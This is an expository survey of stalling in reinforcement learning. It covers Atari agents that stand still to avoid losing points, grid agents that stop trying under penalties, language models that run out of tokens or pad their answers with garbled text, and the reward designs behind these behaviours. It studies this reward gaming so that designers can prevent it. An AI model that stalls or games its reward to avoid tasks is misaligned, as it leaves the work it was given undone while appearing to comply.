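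### Tennis, *Pitfall!* and other Atari games

On 55 Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues compared their learning agents with simple baselines, one of which repeated a single action throughout the game. The learning agents did better than the baselines in 40 of the games. In some of the others, including *Double Dunk*, *Journey Escape* and *Tennis*, they found that doing nothing gave the best score, because an agent that does not play loses no points. They noted that an agent needs fairly elaborate behaviour to win a point in *Tennis*, while simple behaviour is enough to avoid losing one.

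The do-nothing player was a fixed program, so this result shows that stalling scored better than the agents' play, but not that any agent had learned to stall. The cap on episode length, introduced partly because of Tennis, doesn't remove the incentive to stall, because it ends the match without a penalty.

Five years later, Machado and colleagues reported that many of the simpler trained agents did learn to stay still in Tennis and *Pitfall!*. Random play in these games is more likely to lose points than to gain them, so the agents learned that not moving was the best policy in the short term. The researchers also trained two well-known algorithms for 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of continuous play, and neither made much progress in these two games. They added that some of the newest agents could sometimes get past the early losses.

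*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents trained with earlier algorithms stood still or moved back and forth near the start of the game *Pitfall!*. Those algorithms had never scored above zero unless they learned from human demonstrations or played a version of the game without randomness. Many actions in the game lose a few points, but standing still is far from optimal, since there are 32 treasures spread over 255 rooms and the maximum score is 112,000.

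Stalling is also a problem in two-player games. If one player's gain is the other's loss and they are not evenly matched, one of them expects to lose and would benefit from stalling. Terry, Black and Santos (2020), in *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, added two-player modes to the Atari platform. They identified four games in which one player could stall indefinitely by not acting: *Double Dunk*, *Othello*, *Tennis* and *Video Checkers*. They changed the rewards so that a player who stalls for several hundred frames (a matter of seconds) loses the game.

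In PettingZoo's *Tennis*, the Farama Foundation's two-player version, a player who doesn't serve within three seconds loses a point. The opponent doesn't gain that point, so the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

An agent that stands still isn't always stalling. Terry and colleagues trained an agent to play Tennis, and it learned to move to the best spot for returning a basic serve and stay there. They describe this strategy as simple but effective.

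### How later agents got past *Pitfall!*

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) encouraged exploration by adding a novelty bonus to the game's rewards. Within an episode, the bonus for the nth visit to a similar situation is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so the fourth visit brings about half the bonus of the first. An agent that stays in one place receives less and less. Its memory of what it has seen resets before each episode, so the agent can always get a bonus for leaving the first room. A second factor increases the bonus for situations that have been rare throughout training.

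The full agent learned 32 policies at once, each with a different weight on the bonus, including one that maximized only the game's score. That policy averaged 8,400 points in *Pitfall!*, compared with 6,500 for a human player and −3.5 for a similar agent without the bonus. A simpler version with one policy and no long-term factor averaged 15,200. The full agent crossed 14 rooms before it collected its first treasure, so an agent that followed only the score would have received no positive reward for most of the way.

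A novelty bonus can itself reward stalling if the surroundings change on their own. An agent standing in a busy street would keep seeing new pedestrians and cars. To prevent this, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained a network to work out which action the agent had taken between two successive images, so that the network would ignore changes the agent hadn't caused. They tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random on every step. With the trained network, the agent explored the maze systematically. With an untrained one, it only learned to avoid walking into walls, because moving back and forth between two positions kept earning it the bonus.

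*First return, then explore* (2020), a follow-up to *Go-Explore*, reports that Agent57, the successor to Never Give Up, reached superhuman scores on the few remaining Atari games. Go-Explore did so at the same time, using a very different method.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it got there. It repeatedly returns to one of these places, favoring those it has rarely visited, and takes random actions from there. Small losses don't stop this search, because the agent isn't yet following a policy that could learn to avoid them. When the program tracked the explorer's position and room number, it visited all 255 rooms. Without that information, it reached about 22 rooms and found no treasure.

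In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn the best runs into policies that worked despite randomness. These policies averaged 59,494 points in *Pitfall!*. Atari researchers often "clip" rewards, replacing every gain with +1 and every loss with −1. Ecoffet and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.001 instead, because clipping gives too much weight to avoiding small losses.

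The average treasure is worth 3,500 points. Suppose an agent loses one point ten times on the way to each treasure. It gains 3,490 points in the real game, but clipping reduces the treasure's reward to 1 and leaves each loss at −1. The clipped rewards add up to 1 − 10 = −9, so the agent would do better to stand still. Clipping can therefore make stalling optimal in a game where it wasn't optimal before. If the rewards were multiplied by 0.001 instead, the same route would be worth 3.49.

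### A penalty for falling off an invisible path

Atari games are difficult in many ways at once, so it is hard to measure how much of the stalling comes from penalties. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) changed only the rewards in small grid tasks.

In the main task, MysteryPath, the agent has to walk from a starting tile to a visible goal along an invisible path. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same during an episode but changes for the next one, so the agent has to find the safe tiles by trial and error and remember them. An episode lasts at most 128 steps. The agent can only move in four directions and has no explicit no-op, but it can stall by moving around on tiles it knows are safe.

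The researchers trained five types of neural network with memory and one without. They trained each type ten times with different random seeds, for 20 million steps per run. In the basic version, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing else. In the penalty version, it also lost 1/128 for each step off the path, up to a total of 1. They repeated the penalty version with two exploration bonuses, E3B and NovelD. The table shows how often the agents reached the goal in tests during the last fifth of training.

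| Network | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| LSTM | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| RetNet | 16% | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 0% | 31% | 25% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

With the penalty and no bonus, no agent with any type of network reached the goal even once in 20 million steps, so none received the reward that could have taught it to keep trying. For the last 80% of training, the median number of falls per episode was zero and episodes ran to the 128-step limit. The agents still moved in varied ways, but only among tiles where they risked no penalty.

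According to Malegaonkar and colleagues, the penalty doesn't change the optimal policy, because the agent can avoid falling. This is strictly true only if the agent already knows the path, since an agent that has to find it will sometimes fall. But the penalties for falling are small. By the end of training with the E3B bonus, the GatedDeltaNet agent fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.05, and reached the goal 63% of the time. Even if every success came on the last step, its average return would be about 0.28 with the study's discount factor of 0.995, compared with 0 for stalling. The GatedDeltaNet agent trained without the bonus had therefore learned to stall when acting could have earned more.

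Stalling may, however, be the best policy that the network without memory can learn. That network reached the goal in only 6% of episodes when there was no penalty, and eight falls per episode would be enough to cancel that gain.

The E3B and NovelD bonuses both reward novelty. E3B gives a reward at every step, based on how much the current view differs from earlier ones in the episode. NovelD gives one only on the first visit to a place in an episode, and only if the place is sufficiently unfamiliar. In the runs for which Malegaonkar and colleagues list the timing, agents with either bonus first reached the goal within 10,000 steps.

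The E3B bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step and the NovelD bonus only 0.3 times, yet GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with both. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus works by getting the agent moving again and doesn't have to outweigh the penalty. The averages are weak evidence for this. NovelD gives most of its bonus on a few steps, so its bonus for discovering a new tile could still be larger than the penalty for a fall.

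### A similar penalty without the collapse

In a second task, MemoryS13, the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction. In the penalty version, each move subtracts 1/845 from the reward, where 845 is the maximum number of steps. With the penalty, success stayed at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, for three of the five networks with memory, and fell from 76% to 68% for GatedDeltaNet and from 86% to 79% for Mamba-2. When a bonus was added alongside the penalty, all five reached between 84% and 98%.

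Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to MemoryS13's lack of a refuge, a state where the agent can stay without penalty. But in their appendix, they describe a "done" action that is exempt from the penalty and call it a "zero-cost sanctuary". If an agent can repeat that action until time runs out, it does have a refuge.

The value of unskilled play may be a better explanation. An agent that guesses at the junction is right half the time, and even if it takes 100 moves to get there, the penalties add up to only about 0.12. Guessing is therefore worth more than 0.3 after discounting, compared with 0 for waiting. In MysteryPath, an unskilled agent rarely reaches the goal, so most of its attempts bring only penalties. But the two tasks differ in several other ways, and the study didn't test this explanation separately.

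### A small reward for pointless moves

Malegaonkar and colleagues also produced stalling in MysteryPath without negative rewards. In this version, the agent received 1 for reaching the goal and about 0.0008 each time it stepped onto a tile it had already visited. It could collect at most 0.1 from revisiting tiles in 128 steps, and even revisiting them forever would give a discounted total of only about 0.16. Reaching the goal is clearly better, but the success rate of the networks with memory fell from 14–20% to 2–7%.

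The total of 0.16 is small compared with a guaranteed reward of 1, but these agents often failed to reach the goal. An agent that reaches it 14% of the time can expect about 0.14 from trying, and much less early in training. While its success rate is below about 10%, it can earn more by revisiting old tiles than by trying for the goal.

Adding the E3B bonus again restored the success rate, to 55% for RetNet and 62% for GatedDeltaNet. These rates were nearly the same as with the bonus and no reward for revisiting tiles. Frequent small rewards weren't harmful in themselves. When the agents instead received a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet reached the goal 75% of the time and GatedDeltaNet 67%, without any exploration bonus.

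### Evidence from other games

In *Mountain Car*, waiting is penalized as much as acting, so the car has nowhere to wait without a penalty, as it would in MysteryPath. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) examines whether randomly returning an agent to its starting point during training helps. In one experiment, the researchers extended the valley to make the task harder and kept the usual penalty for every step. Resetting made little difference across 2,048 runs for each resetting rate, because the penalty already gave the agent enough information to explore.

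In *PokeRL* (2026), agents learning to play *Pokémon Red* quickly settled into pressing the A button, opening menus or doing nothing. Large penalties for these actions made the total rewards strongly negative and training unstable. The developers then removed two of the menu buttons and introduced smaller penalties of 0.1 after three presses of the same button in a row and a further 0.2 after five. They also added a tiny reward for using a variety of buttons.

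The entropy of the agents' choices, a measure of their variety, rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits, equivalent to going from an even choice between 2.3 buttons to one between 3.5. The agents repeated themselves less, but they may not have made more progress in the game. The developers changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the penalties contributed.

A simulated tennis player is a more ambiguous example. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) trained an agent that won at least 98% of its matches against evenly matched opponents but tended to play long rallies and safe shots. The agent received a reward of 0.05 for every shot that kept a rally going and a penalty of about 1 for losing a point, so it had some incentive to prolong points.

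But safe shots were also a good way to win. In Mohan's table of basic probabilities, a neutral shot wins the point 9% of the time, loses it 7% of the time and otherwise continues the rally. A player that always chose it would win about 56% of rallies, compared with 52% for one that always chose the aggressive shot. So the agent's caution is not clear evidence of stalling.

### Language-model agents that run out of steps

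A language-model agent that searches databases or operates software can stall by continuing to work without ever submitting a result. Several studies from 2026 count how often agents reach a step limit, but an agent can also reach the limit because it is slow or the task is long.

*GRASP* (2026) tests ways for language-model agents to improve themselves, partly on tasks that involve searching medical records. GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, failed more often by using up the eight actions it was allowed than by giving a wrong answer. On two types of task, it reached the limit in roughly 37–40% of attempts because it spent its actions paging through search results. This looks more like inefficient work under a tight limit than an attempt to avoid answering.

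In *RestoreBench* (2026), language-model agents try to get calculations for a simulated power grid to work again. For runs that hit the time limit, *RestoreBench* counts the agent's model calls per change made to the grid. A high count means the agent deliberated a lot and acted little, but it doesn't show why.

Giving an agent more time doesn't necessarily lead to more stalling. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) tested an agent that had to put several objects in the right places. Its success rate was 51.5% with a limit of 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100. The researchers suggest that a generous limit may lead the agent to keep exploring instead of committing to a placement, but the drop of 0.6 percentage points between 50 and 100 steps is too small to be strong evidence of this.

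An agent trained to decide when to stop can also stop early. In *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026), an agent searches for information until it judges that it has enough, up to a limit of 20 rounds. On three of the four main tests, it stopped within five rounds for at least 82.8% of questions, and on all four it reached the limit for at most 4.7%. At the limit, the system assembles a result from whatever the agent has found, so the agent can't avoid a result by continuing to search.

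## Do negative rewards make language models reason for longer?

Language models often write more when they are wrong than when they are right, and some researchers blame negative rewards. Under the usual training objective, a model gains nothing by delaying a wrong answer. So if negative rewards lengthen answers, the cause must be either how designers score unfinished answers or how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that learning from wrong answers tends to lengthen a model's text, but this can happen even when no reward is negative.

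### When running out of tokens pays

A language model usually gets one reward, at the end of its answer, with γ = 1, so writing more first doesn't reduce a penalty. The agent in a thought MDP could avoid the penalty by taking zero-reward thought actions forever, but a language model's episode ends when it writes an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length, as Yang and colleagues note. A model that never finishes its answer therefore gets whatever reward the designer assigns to answers that reach the limit.

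Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave a reward of 1 to a response containing the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A response that reaches the length limit without answering therefore gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Other designs give it a lower reward. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, asked models to put the final answer in a box, and in some of their experiments they gave −0.5 for a wrong boxed answer and −1 for no boxed answer. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for an overlong one.

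| Scoring | Right | Wrong | Hits the limit | Can stalling pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | No, it ties with a wrong answer |
| Fatemi and colleagues | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | No |
| *Towards Flash Thinking* | 1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Hypothetical | 1 | −1 | 0 | Yes, if the model is right less than half the time |

Only the last scheme recreates the incentive to stall. A model with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if it answered, but could get 0 by writing until it ran out of tokens.

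A designer can also encourage endless text without using penalties. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, reports that the developers at first required only an opening tag before the reasoning. Responses quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat, because the model added endless garbled text after its answer. The developers then gave credit only to responses that ended properly, which stopped this growth.

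A model might be able to avoid an expected loss by declining to answer. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for an error and 0 for "I don't know". If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so it should decline when p is below one half. Delaying gains it nothing, because the reward for declining is 0 however long it reasons first. It should still reason before declining if that might raise p above one half.

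### The argument from PPO's loss

Fatemi and colleagues argue that answers get longer because of the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. They analyse proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic. After each token, the critic estimates the value of the text so far, which here means the expected final reward.

PPO uses these estimates to work out an advantage for each token. It first calculates how much the critic's estimate changed when the model added the token. For the last token, this change is the actual reward minus the critic's last estimate, which Fatemi and colleagues call R. A token's advantage is its own change plus all later ones, with each later change multiplied by another factor of λ (lambda):

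Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the change at token t. This method is called generalised advantage estimation, and λ is usually 0.95. The last token then gets all of R, the one before it gets 95%, and a token 100 places before the last gets about 0.6%.

Suppose the critic's estimate barely moves until the end, so that only R matters. The weights on R add up to about 1/(1 − λ) = 20, however long the answer is. PPO's loss, as Fatemi and colleagues define it, is roughly minus the average advantage over all T tokens. Their Theorem 1 therefore gives a loss of about

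−R / (T(1 − λ))

If R is −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.001 for a 10,000-token answer, so the longer answer has the lower loss. If R is +0.5, the losses are −0.01 and −0.001, so the shorter answer has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long answers when rewards are negative and short answers when they are positive.

The theorem also has an error term of up to 20 times the biggest change in the critic's estimate between neighbouring tokens. The main term is certain to be larger only if no change exceeds 0.0005 at 1,000 tokens, or 0.00005 at 10,000 tokens. A critic that noticeably lowered its estimate when the model made a mistake would break this condition.

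Fatemi and colleagues tested the idea on a small version of DeepSeek's R1 with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on four olympiad problems that it had never solved, even with extensive sampling, so its reward was always −0.5. Answers could be up to 20,000 tokens long. The loss fell as the answers grew longer, which the researchers call direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth.

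The correlation is weak evidence that negative rewards make language models reason for longer. The formula divides by the length of the answer, so the loss would fall if answers grew for any reason. Comparing the run with others that had a constant reward of 0 or +0.5 would be a better test.

### What the updates do to length

A lower loss for longer answers doesn't necessarily mean that training makes answers longer. The length of a sampled answer is already fixed, so training can only make the tokens in that answer more or less likely next time.

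*Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026) uses a standard identity. If the program makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its score, or less likely when the score is negative, the average update points in the direction that raises the expected score fastest.

If every answer scores −0.5, no change to the model can raise the expected score, so the average update is zero. Individual updates still move the model, but in random directions. If the program divides each score by the answer's length, an answer of T tokens scores −0.5/T. Longer answers then score higher, so the average update favours them.

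Setting λ below 1 also favours longer answers. Suppose the critic always predicts 0 and the model can either stop now or write one more token and then stop. With a final reward of −0.5 and λ = 0.95, stopping has an advantage of −0.5 and continuing has an advantage of −0.475, so the update shifts probability towards continuing. Here λ acts as a discount factor of 0.95 even though γ is 1, which restores the incentive to delay a loss.

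The table compares four ways of calculating the loss when R is −0.5 and the critic always predicts 0.

| λ | Loss over the answer | Loss at 1,000 tokens | Loss at 10,000 tokens | Average effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Averaged | 0.01 | 0.001 | Longer |
| 0.95 | Summed | 10 | 10 | Longer |
| 1 | Averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | Longer |
| 1 | Summed | 500 | 5,000 | None |

The size of the loss doesn't reliably show which length training favours. In the second and third rows, the loss is the same for both lengths, yet training favours longer answers. In the last row, the longer answer has ten times the loss, but the average update favours neither length. Fatemi and colleagues reach the right conclusion for their own case, in the first row, but their reasoning would lead to the wrong conclusion in the other three.

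All four rows assume a critic that hasn't learned anything. If it learned to predict −0.5, R would be 0 and the effect would disappear. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty for changing the critic too quickly prevents this by keeping its estimates between 0 and the true return. R then has the same sign as the reward. But if the critic started out wrongly predicting −0.8 and the reward was −0.5, R would be +0.3 and training would favour shorter answers.

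PPO can shorten answers. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained models on tasks that need long reasoning, with λ at 0.95 and a critic that started as a copy of a reward model. Answers became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell. *VAPO* (2025) attributes this to the critic's starting point, since a reward model has a different objective from a critic. It trains the critic before training the model. It also sets λ separately for the critic and for the model's updates, and recommends 1 for the critic.

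Another experiment by Fatemi and colleagues shows that a negative average reward doesn't always lead to longer answers. They trained the model on three sets of four competition problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, so the average was positive only if accuracy was above one third. In the two harder sets, the average reward therefore started below zero, at about −0.13 and −0.26 or lower. Answers still became shorter in all three sets as accuracy improved.

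### Negative advantages without negative rewards

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

Suppose two of eight answers are right, with rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. No reward is negative, so the rewards meet Hanna and Corrado's assumption, but training still pushes the model away from its wrong answers.

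As we saw earlier, adding a constant to every reward has no effect in GRPO. Neither does replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with 1 and −1. This doubles the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, but it also doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. When there are only two possible rewards, making the lower one negative therefore doesn't change how answers develop.

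A third possible reward can change the advantages. Suppose two of the eight answers are right and get 1, four are wrong and get −1, and two say "I don't know" and get 0. The advantages are about +1.51, −0.90 and +0.30, so training encourages the model both to answer correctly and to say "I don't know". If answers that hit the token limit got the 0 instead, training would encourage the model to hit the limit.

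In GRPO, when every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is 0. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train the same small model on four olympiad problems that it couldn't solve. Its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, whereas they had grown under PPO.

They suggest that the cause was the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its original behaviour. Algorithms calculate this penalty for each token, so a longer answer may accumulate more of it, which would work against any lengthening from negative rewards. This explanation is uncertain, though, because the usual GRPO formula averages the penalty over the answer's tokens, so a longer answer doesn't automatically have a larger penalty.

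### The dispute over dividing by length

DeepSeek reported that the answers of its R1-Zero model grew steadily longer during GRPO training, and many researchers took this as a sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues argued that part of the growth could come from a flaw in the algorithm. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so longer wrong answers get a weaker penalty on each token and shorter right answers get a stronger boost. For example, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 contributes −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000.

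We can work out the effect in a simple model like Schwab's, where training adjusts the probability of each complete answer separately. Suppose a model gives a right answer of 100 tokens half the time, and wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens a quarter of the time each. With division by length, the update pushes down the short wrong answer nearly four times as hard as the long one. Wrong answers become rarer, but the remaining ones are longer on average. Without the division, the update pushes both down equally.

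Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, although PPO's original formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, in which all texts have the same length and the division is harmless.

Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with ordinary GRPO by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school competition problems. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO avoided most of this later growth, and its wrong answers on test problems were much shorter than GRPO's. Because Liu and colleagues removed both divisions together, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

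Fatemi and colleagues reject this explanation because a longer answer also has more tokens to add up, so the total grows along with the length that GRPO divides it by. This is true of the size of the loss, but Schwab's identity already includes every token and still shows that dividing a constant negative score by length favours longer answers.

Fatemi and colleagues' own explanation focuses on the end-of-sequence token. Their Theorem 2 shows that if an answer has a negative advantage, making the model less likely to stop where it did reduces the loss. The proof keeps the earlier tokens fixed, but in practice the same update also makes those tokens less likely, and each of them was a choice to continue. If the loss isn't divided by length and every answer has the same advantage, the two effects cancel on average.

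Their Theorem 3 concerns two right answers of different lengths. Training usually reinforces the shorter one more strongly, because the result depends on the ratio of their lengths. That ratio comes from the division that Liu and colleagues want to remove, so for right answers the two groups rely on much the same mechanism.

Dividing by length can also reduce accuracy. In an example from Schwab, a model gives a 100-step wrong answer 10% of the time, a one-step right answer 10% of the time and a 100-step right answer 80% of the time. The average update favours the short right answer so strongly that it takes probability from the long one, and the chance of a wrong answer rises. The example shows only the immediate effect. In a separate simulation, the method with division lost reward at first but eventually did better than the method without it.

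Later studies suggest that the division has a modest effect in GRPO:

- *R²PO* (2026) compares an early stage of GRPO training with a later one on 100 grade-school maths problems. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right answers stayed at 212.
- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias isn't very significant in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It has a larger effect in GSPO, a related method that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. Right answers then dominate the updates, and answers get shorter.

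### Learning only from right or wrong answers

Some researchers have tested the effect of sign more directly by calculating advantages as usual, then training one model only on answers with positive advantages and another only on answers with negative advantages. This changes the sign of the training signal, but not the sign of the reward itself.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote shorter text when they learned only from right answers and longer text when they learned only from wrong ones. They also trained a model on both kinds of answers and multiplied the advantages of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Giving wrong answers more weight led to longer text. Doubling the weight of right answers had a similar effect to halving the weight of wrong ones, so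 the ratio of the two weights mattered more than their absolute size.

The extra text wasn't always useful. One of the models eventually produced garbled characters when it learned only from wrong answers, and it began to guess without reasoning when it learned only from right ones. Tang and colleagues explain that penalising a wrong answer makes the tokens the model used less likely, but doesn't teach it which tokens to use instead.

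Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, also tested whether division by length was responsible. They limited answers to about 8,000 tokens instead of 32,000 and measured how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on a competition test. A bigger loss suggests the model relied more on long answers.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Learned only from wrong answers | Learned only from right answers |
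|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division by length | 5.3 points lost | 3.8 points lost |
| GRPO without the length bias | 4.9 points lost | 3.7 points lost |

Removing the bias narrowed the gap only slightly, from 1.5 points to 1.2, so dividing by length probably doesn't fully explain the gap. This evidence is indirect because Mu and colleagues compared accuracy under the two limits rather than the lengths of the answers.

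The remaining gap is surprising in theory. For a single problem, making wrong answers rarer is the same as making right answers more common. Schwab's formulas imply that, without division by length, learning from right answers and learning from wrong answers push a model in the same direction on average. The two can still differ across a set of problems, because GRPO weights the problems differently in each case. If one of eight answers is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Learning from right answers therefore puts more weight on hard problems, and learning from wrong answers puts more weight on easy ones. Real training also uses small samples and limits the size of each update, so it may not follow the average.

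*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When a model learned from both right and wrong answers, its wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. Its wrong answers stayed about as long as its right ones when it learned only from right answers.

The models' wrong answers may not be comparable, though. The model that learned only from right answers solved 54% of the test puzzles, while the model trained with GRPO solved 71%. The puzzles that the GRPO model got wrong were therefore probably harder, and harder puzzles may need longer attempts.

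Strengthening the negative signal can also stop answers from shrinking. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary perfect answer to each group, so that a group of wrong answers still gets negative advantages. On test problems, answers steadily became shorter under GRPO and PPO, but under NGRPO they shrank at first and then levelled off. Negative advantages don't lengthen answers in every task, though. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO to answer questions about sound recordings ended up writing almost no reasoning.

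### Other explanations for long wrong answers

Wrong answers can be longer because hard problems take longer and models fail at them more often. Fatemi and colleagues found that right answers tended to be shorter in models with and without reinforcement learning. On a standard mathematics test, the small R1 model averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 tokens when it was right and 1,107 when it was wrong. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers therefore can't show that negative rewards caused the difference.

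Data from training runs have the same problem. *DLER* (2025) reports that answers were much longer on problems where all 16 attempts earned 0 than on problems where all 16 earned 1. According to *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models that face unsolvable problems often write nearly to the token limit.

Length can also cause errors, because a model that runs out of tokens may not reach its answer. *SortedRL* (2026) gives this as a partial explanation for why longer answers score lower. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), accuracy was 92% for the shortest tenth of answers and 14% for those that reached the token limit.

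*Unlocking the Critic* also changed how its reward depended on length. Training a model with a learned score that favoured shorter answers made its answers 35% shorter. Fully correcting the score for length made answers 34% longer. Neither change meant that shorter or longer answers were more often correct. This is stronger evidence that rewards can affect length than a comparison of right and wrong answers, because the experiment changed the reward directly.

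Finally, a model may write more because thinking helps. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length rose together during training. Hanna and Corrado's theory allows for this, since a thought can lead a model to a better way of answering. The results for Dr. GRPO also fit this explanation, because answers still grew with the reward after Liu and colleagues removed the length bias.

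Fatemi and colleagues suggest that longer responses may lead to correct answers, rather than the reverse. Negative rewards first make the model write more, the extra text occasionally leads to a right answer, and training then reinforces that text. If so, a model could learn useful reasoning as a side effect of rewards that make it write more.

Some of the extra text seems to be of little use. When *Ring-Zero* raised the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000, answers became nearly twice as long but earned little extra reward. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's answers contained self-reflection more often than those of the model it was trained from, but that answers with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

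## How can designers make waiting cost something?

To stop an agent from stalling, designers have to lower the value of waiting relative to acting. They can penalize each step, discount later rewards, subtract the agent's average reward at each step, or limit the length of an episode. But discounting and subtracting the average reward make delay more attractive when the agent expects a loss.

### Charging for each step

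If acting has an expected loss of L, then by the earlier condition for waiting, the agent should act once the charge for each waiting step, c, exceeds (1 − γ)L. In the corridor with a reward of −1 per move and γ = 0.9, walking to the dock from cell 7 loses 2.71, so a charge above 0.27 per pause makes the robot move. From cell 1, where the loss is 6.13, the charge has to exceed 0.61.

If the designer can't tell waiting from useful work, the per-step penalty c may have to apply to every step until the task ends. It must then be larger than a penalty on waiting alone, because it also lowers the return from acting. For a task that takes n steps, c must exceed (1 − γ)L/γⁿ, which is 0.37 from cell 7 and 1.58 from cell 1.

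Without discounting, the required penalty per waiting step depends on the step limit. If each waiting step has a penalty of c and a run ends after H steps with no further penalty, waiting until the end gives a total penalty of cH. This exceeds a loss of L only if c is greater than L/H. For a loss of 1 and a limit of 10,000 tokens, c only needs to exceed 0.0001 per token.

Too large a penalty per thought discourages useful thinking. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a run that reaches its limit of 100 thoughts earns 0. A model would be right 30% of the time if it answered at once and 45% of the time after ten thoughts, so answering earns −0.4 on average at once and −0.1 after ten thoughts. With no penalty, the model does best to keep thinking until it reaches the limit. With a penalty between about 0.001 and 0.03 per thought, it should think ten times and then answer.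 Above 0.03, it should answer immediately.

The model may also be able to quit, for example by replying "I don't know" for a reward of 0. Any penalty for thinking then makes a model that would have stalled quit instead, and a large enough penalty makes it abandon tasks that are worth doing. If ten thoughts would raise its accuracy to 60%, thinking and then answering is worth 0.2 minus the penalties, so it should quit if the penalty per thought is more than 0.02.

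*Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a similar effect in a simulated decision-maker that can wait for more evidence before choosing. The penalty for each wait started at 0.12 and rose towards 1.5 during the experiment. The decision-maker learned to take longer and became more accurate while the penalty was low, then began to decide sooner as the penalty rose.

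### Charging for a change of plan

An early penalty for thinking applied only when the agent changed its plan. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained Atari agents that follow one sub-policy, called an option, until it ends and then pick another. Without a penalty, the agents learned to end every option after a single step. The researchers therefore subtracted a deliberation cost, η (eta), for each switch, so that an agent keeps its current option unless a fresh choice is worth at least η more.

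| Game | No cost | η = 0.01 | η = 0.02 | η = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 535 | 880 | 854 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 4,700 | 5,400 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 395 | 421 | 430 | 363 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 19,805 | 20,100 | 13,490 |

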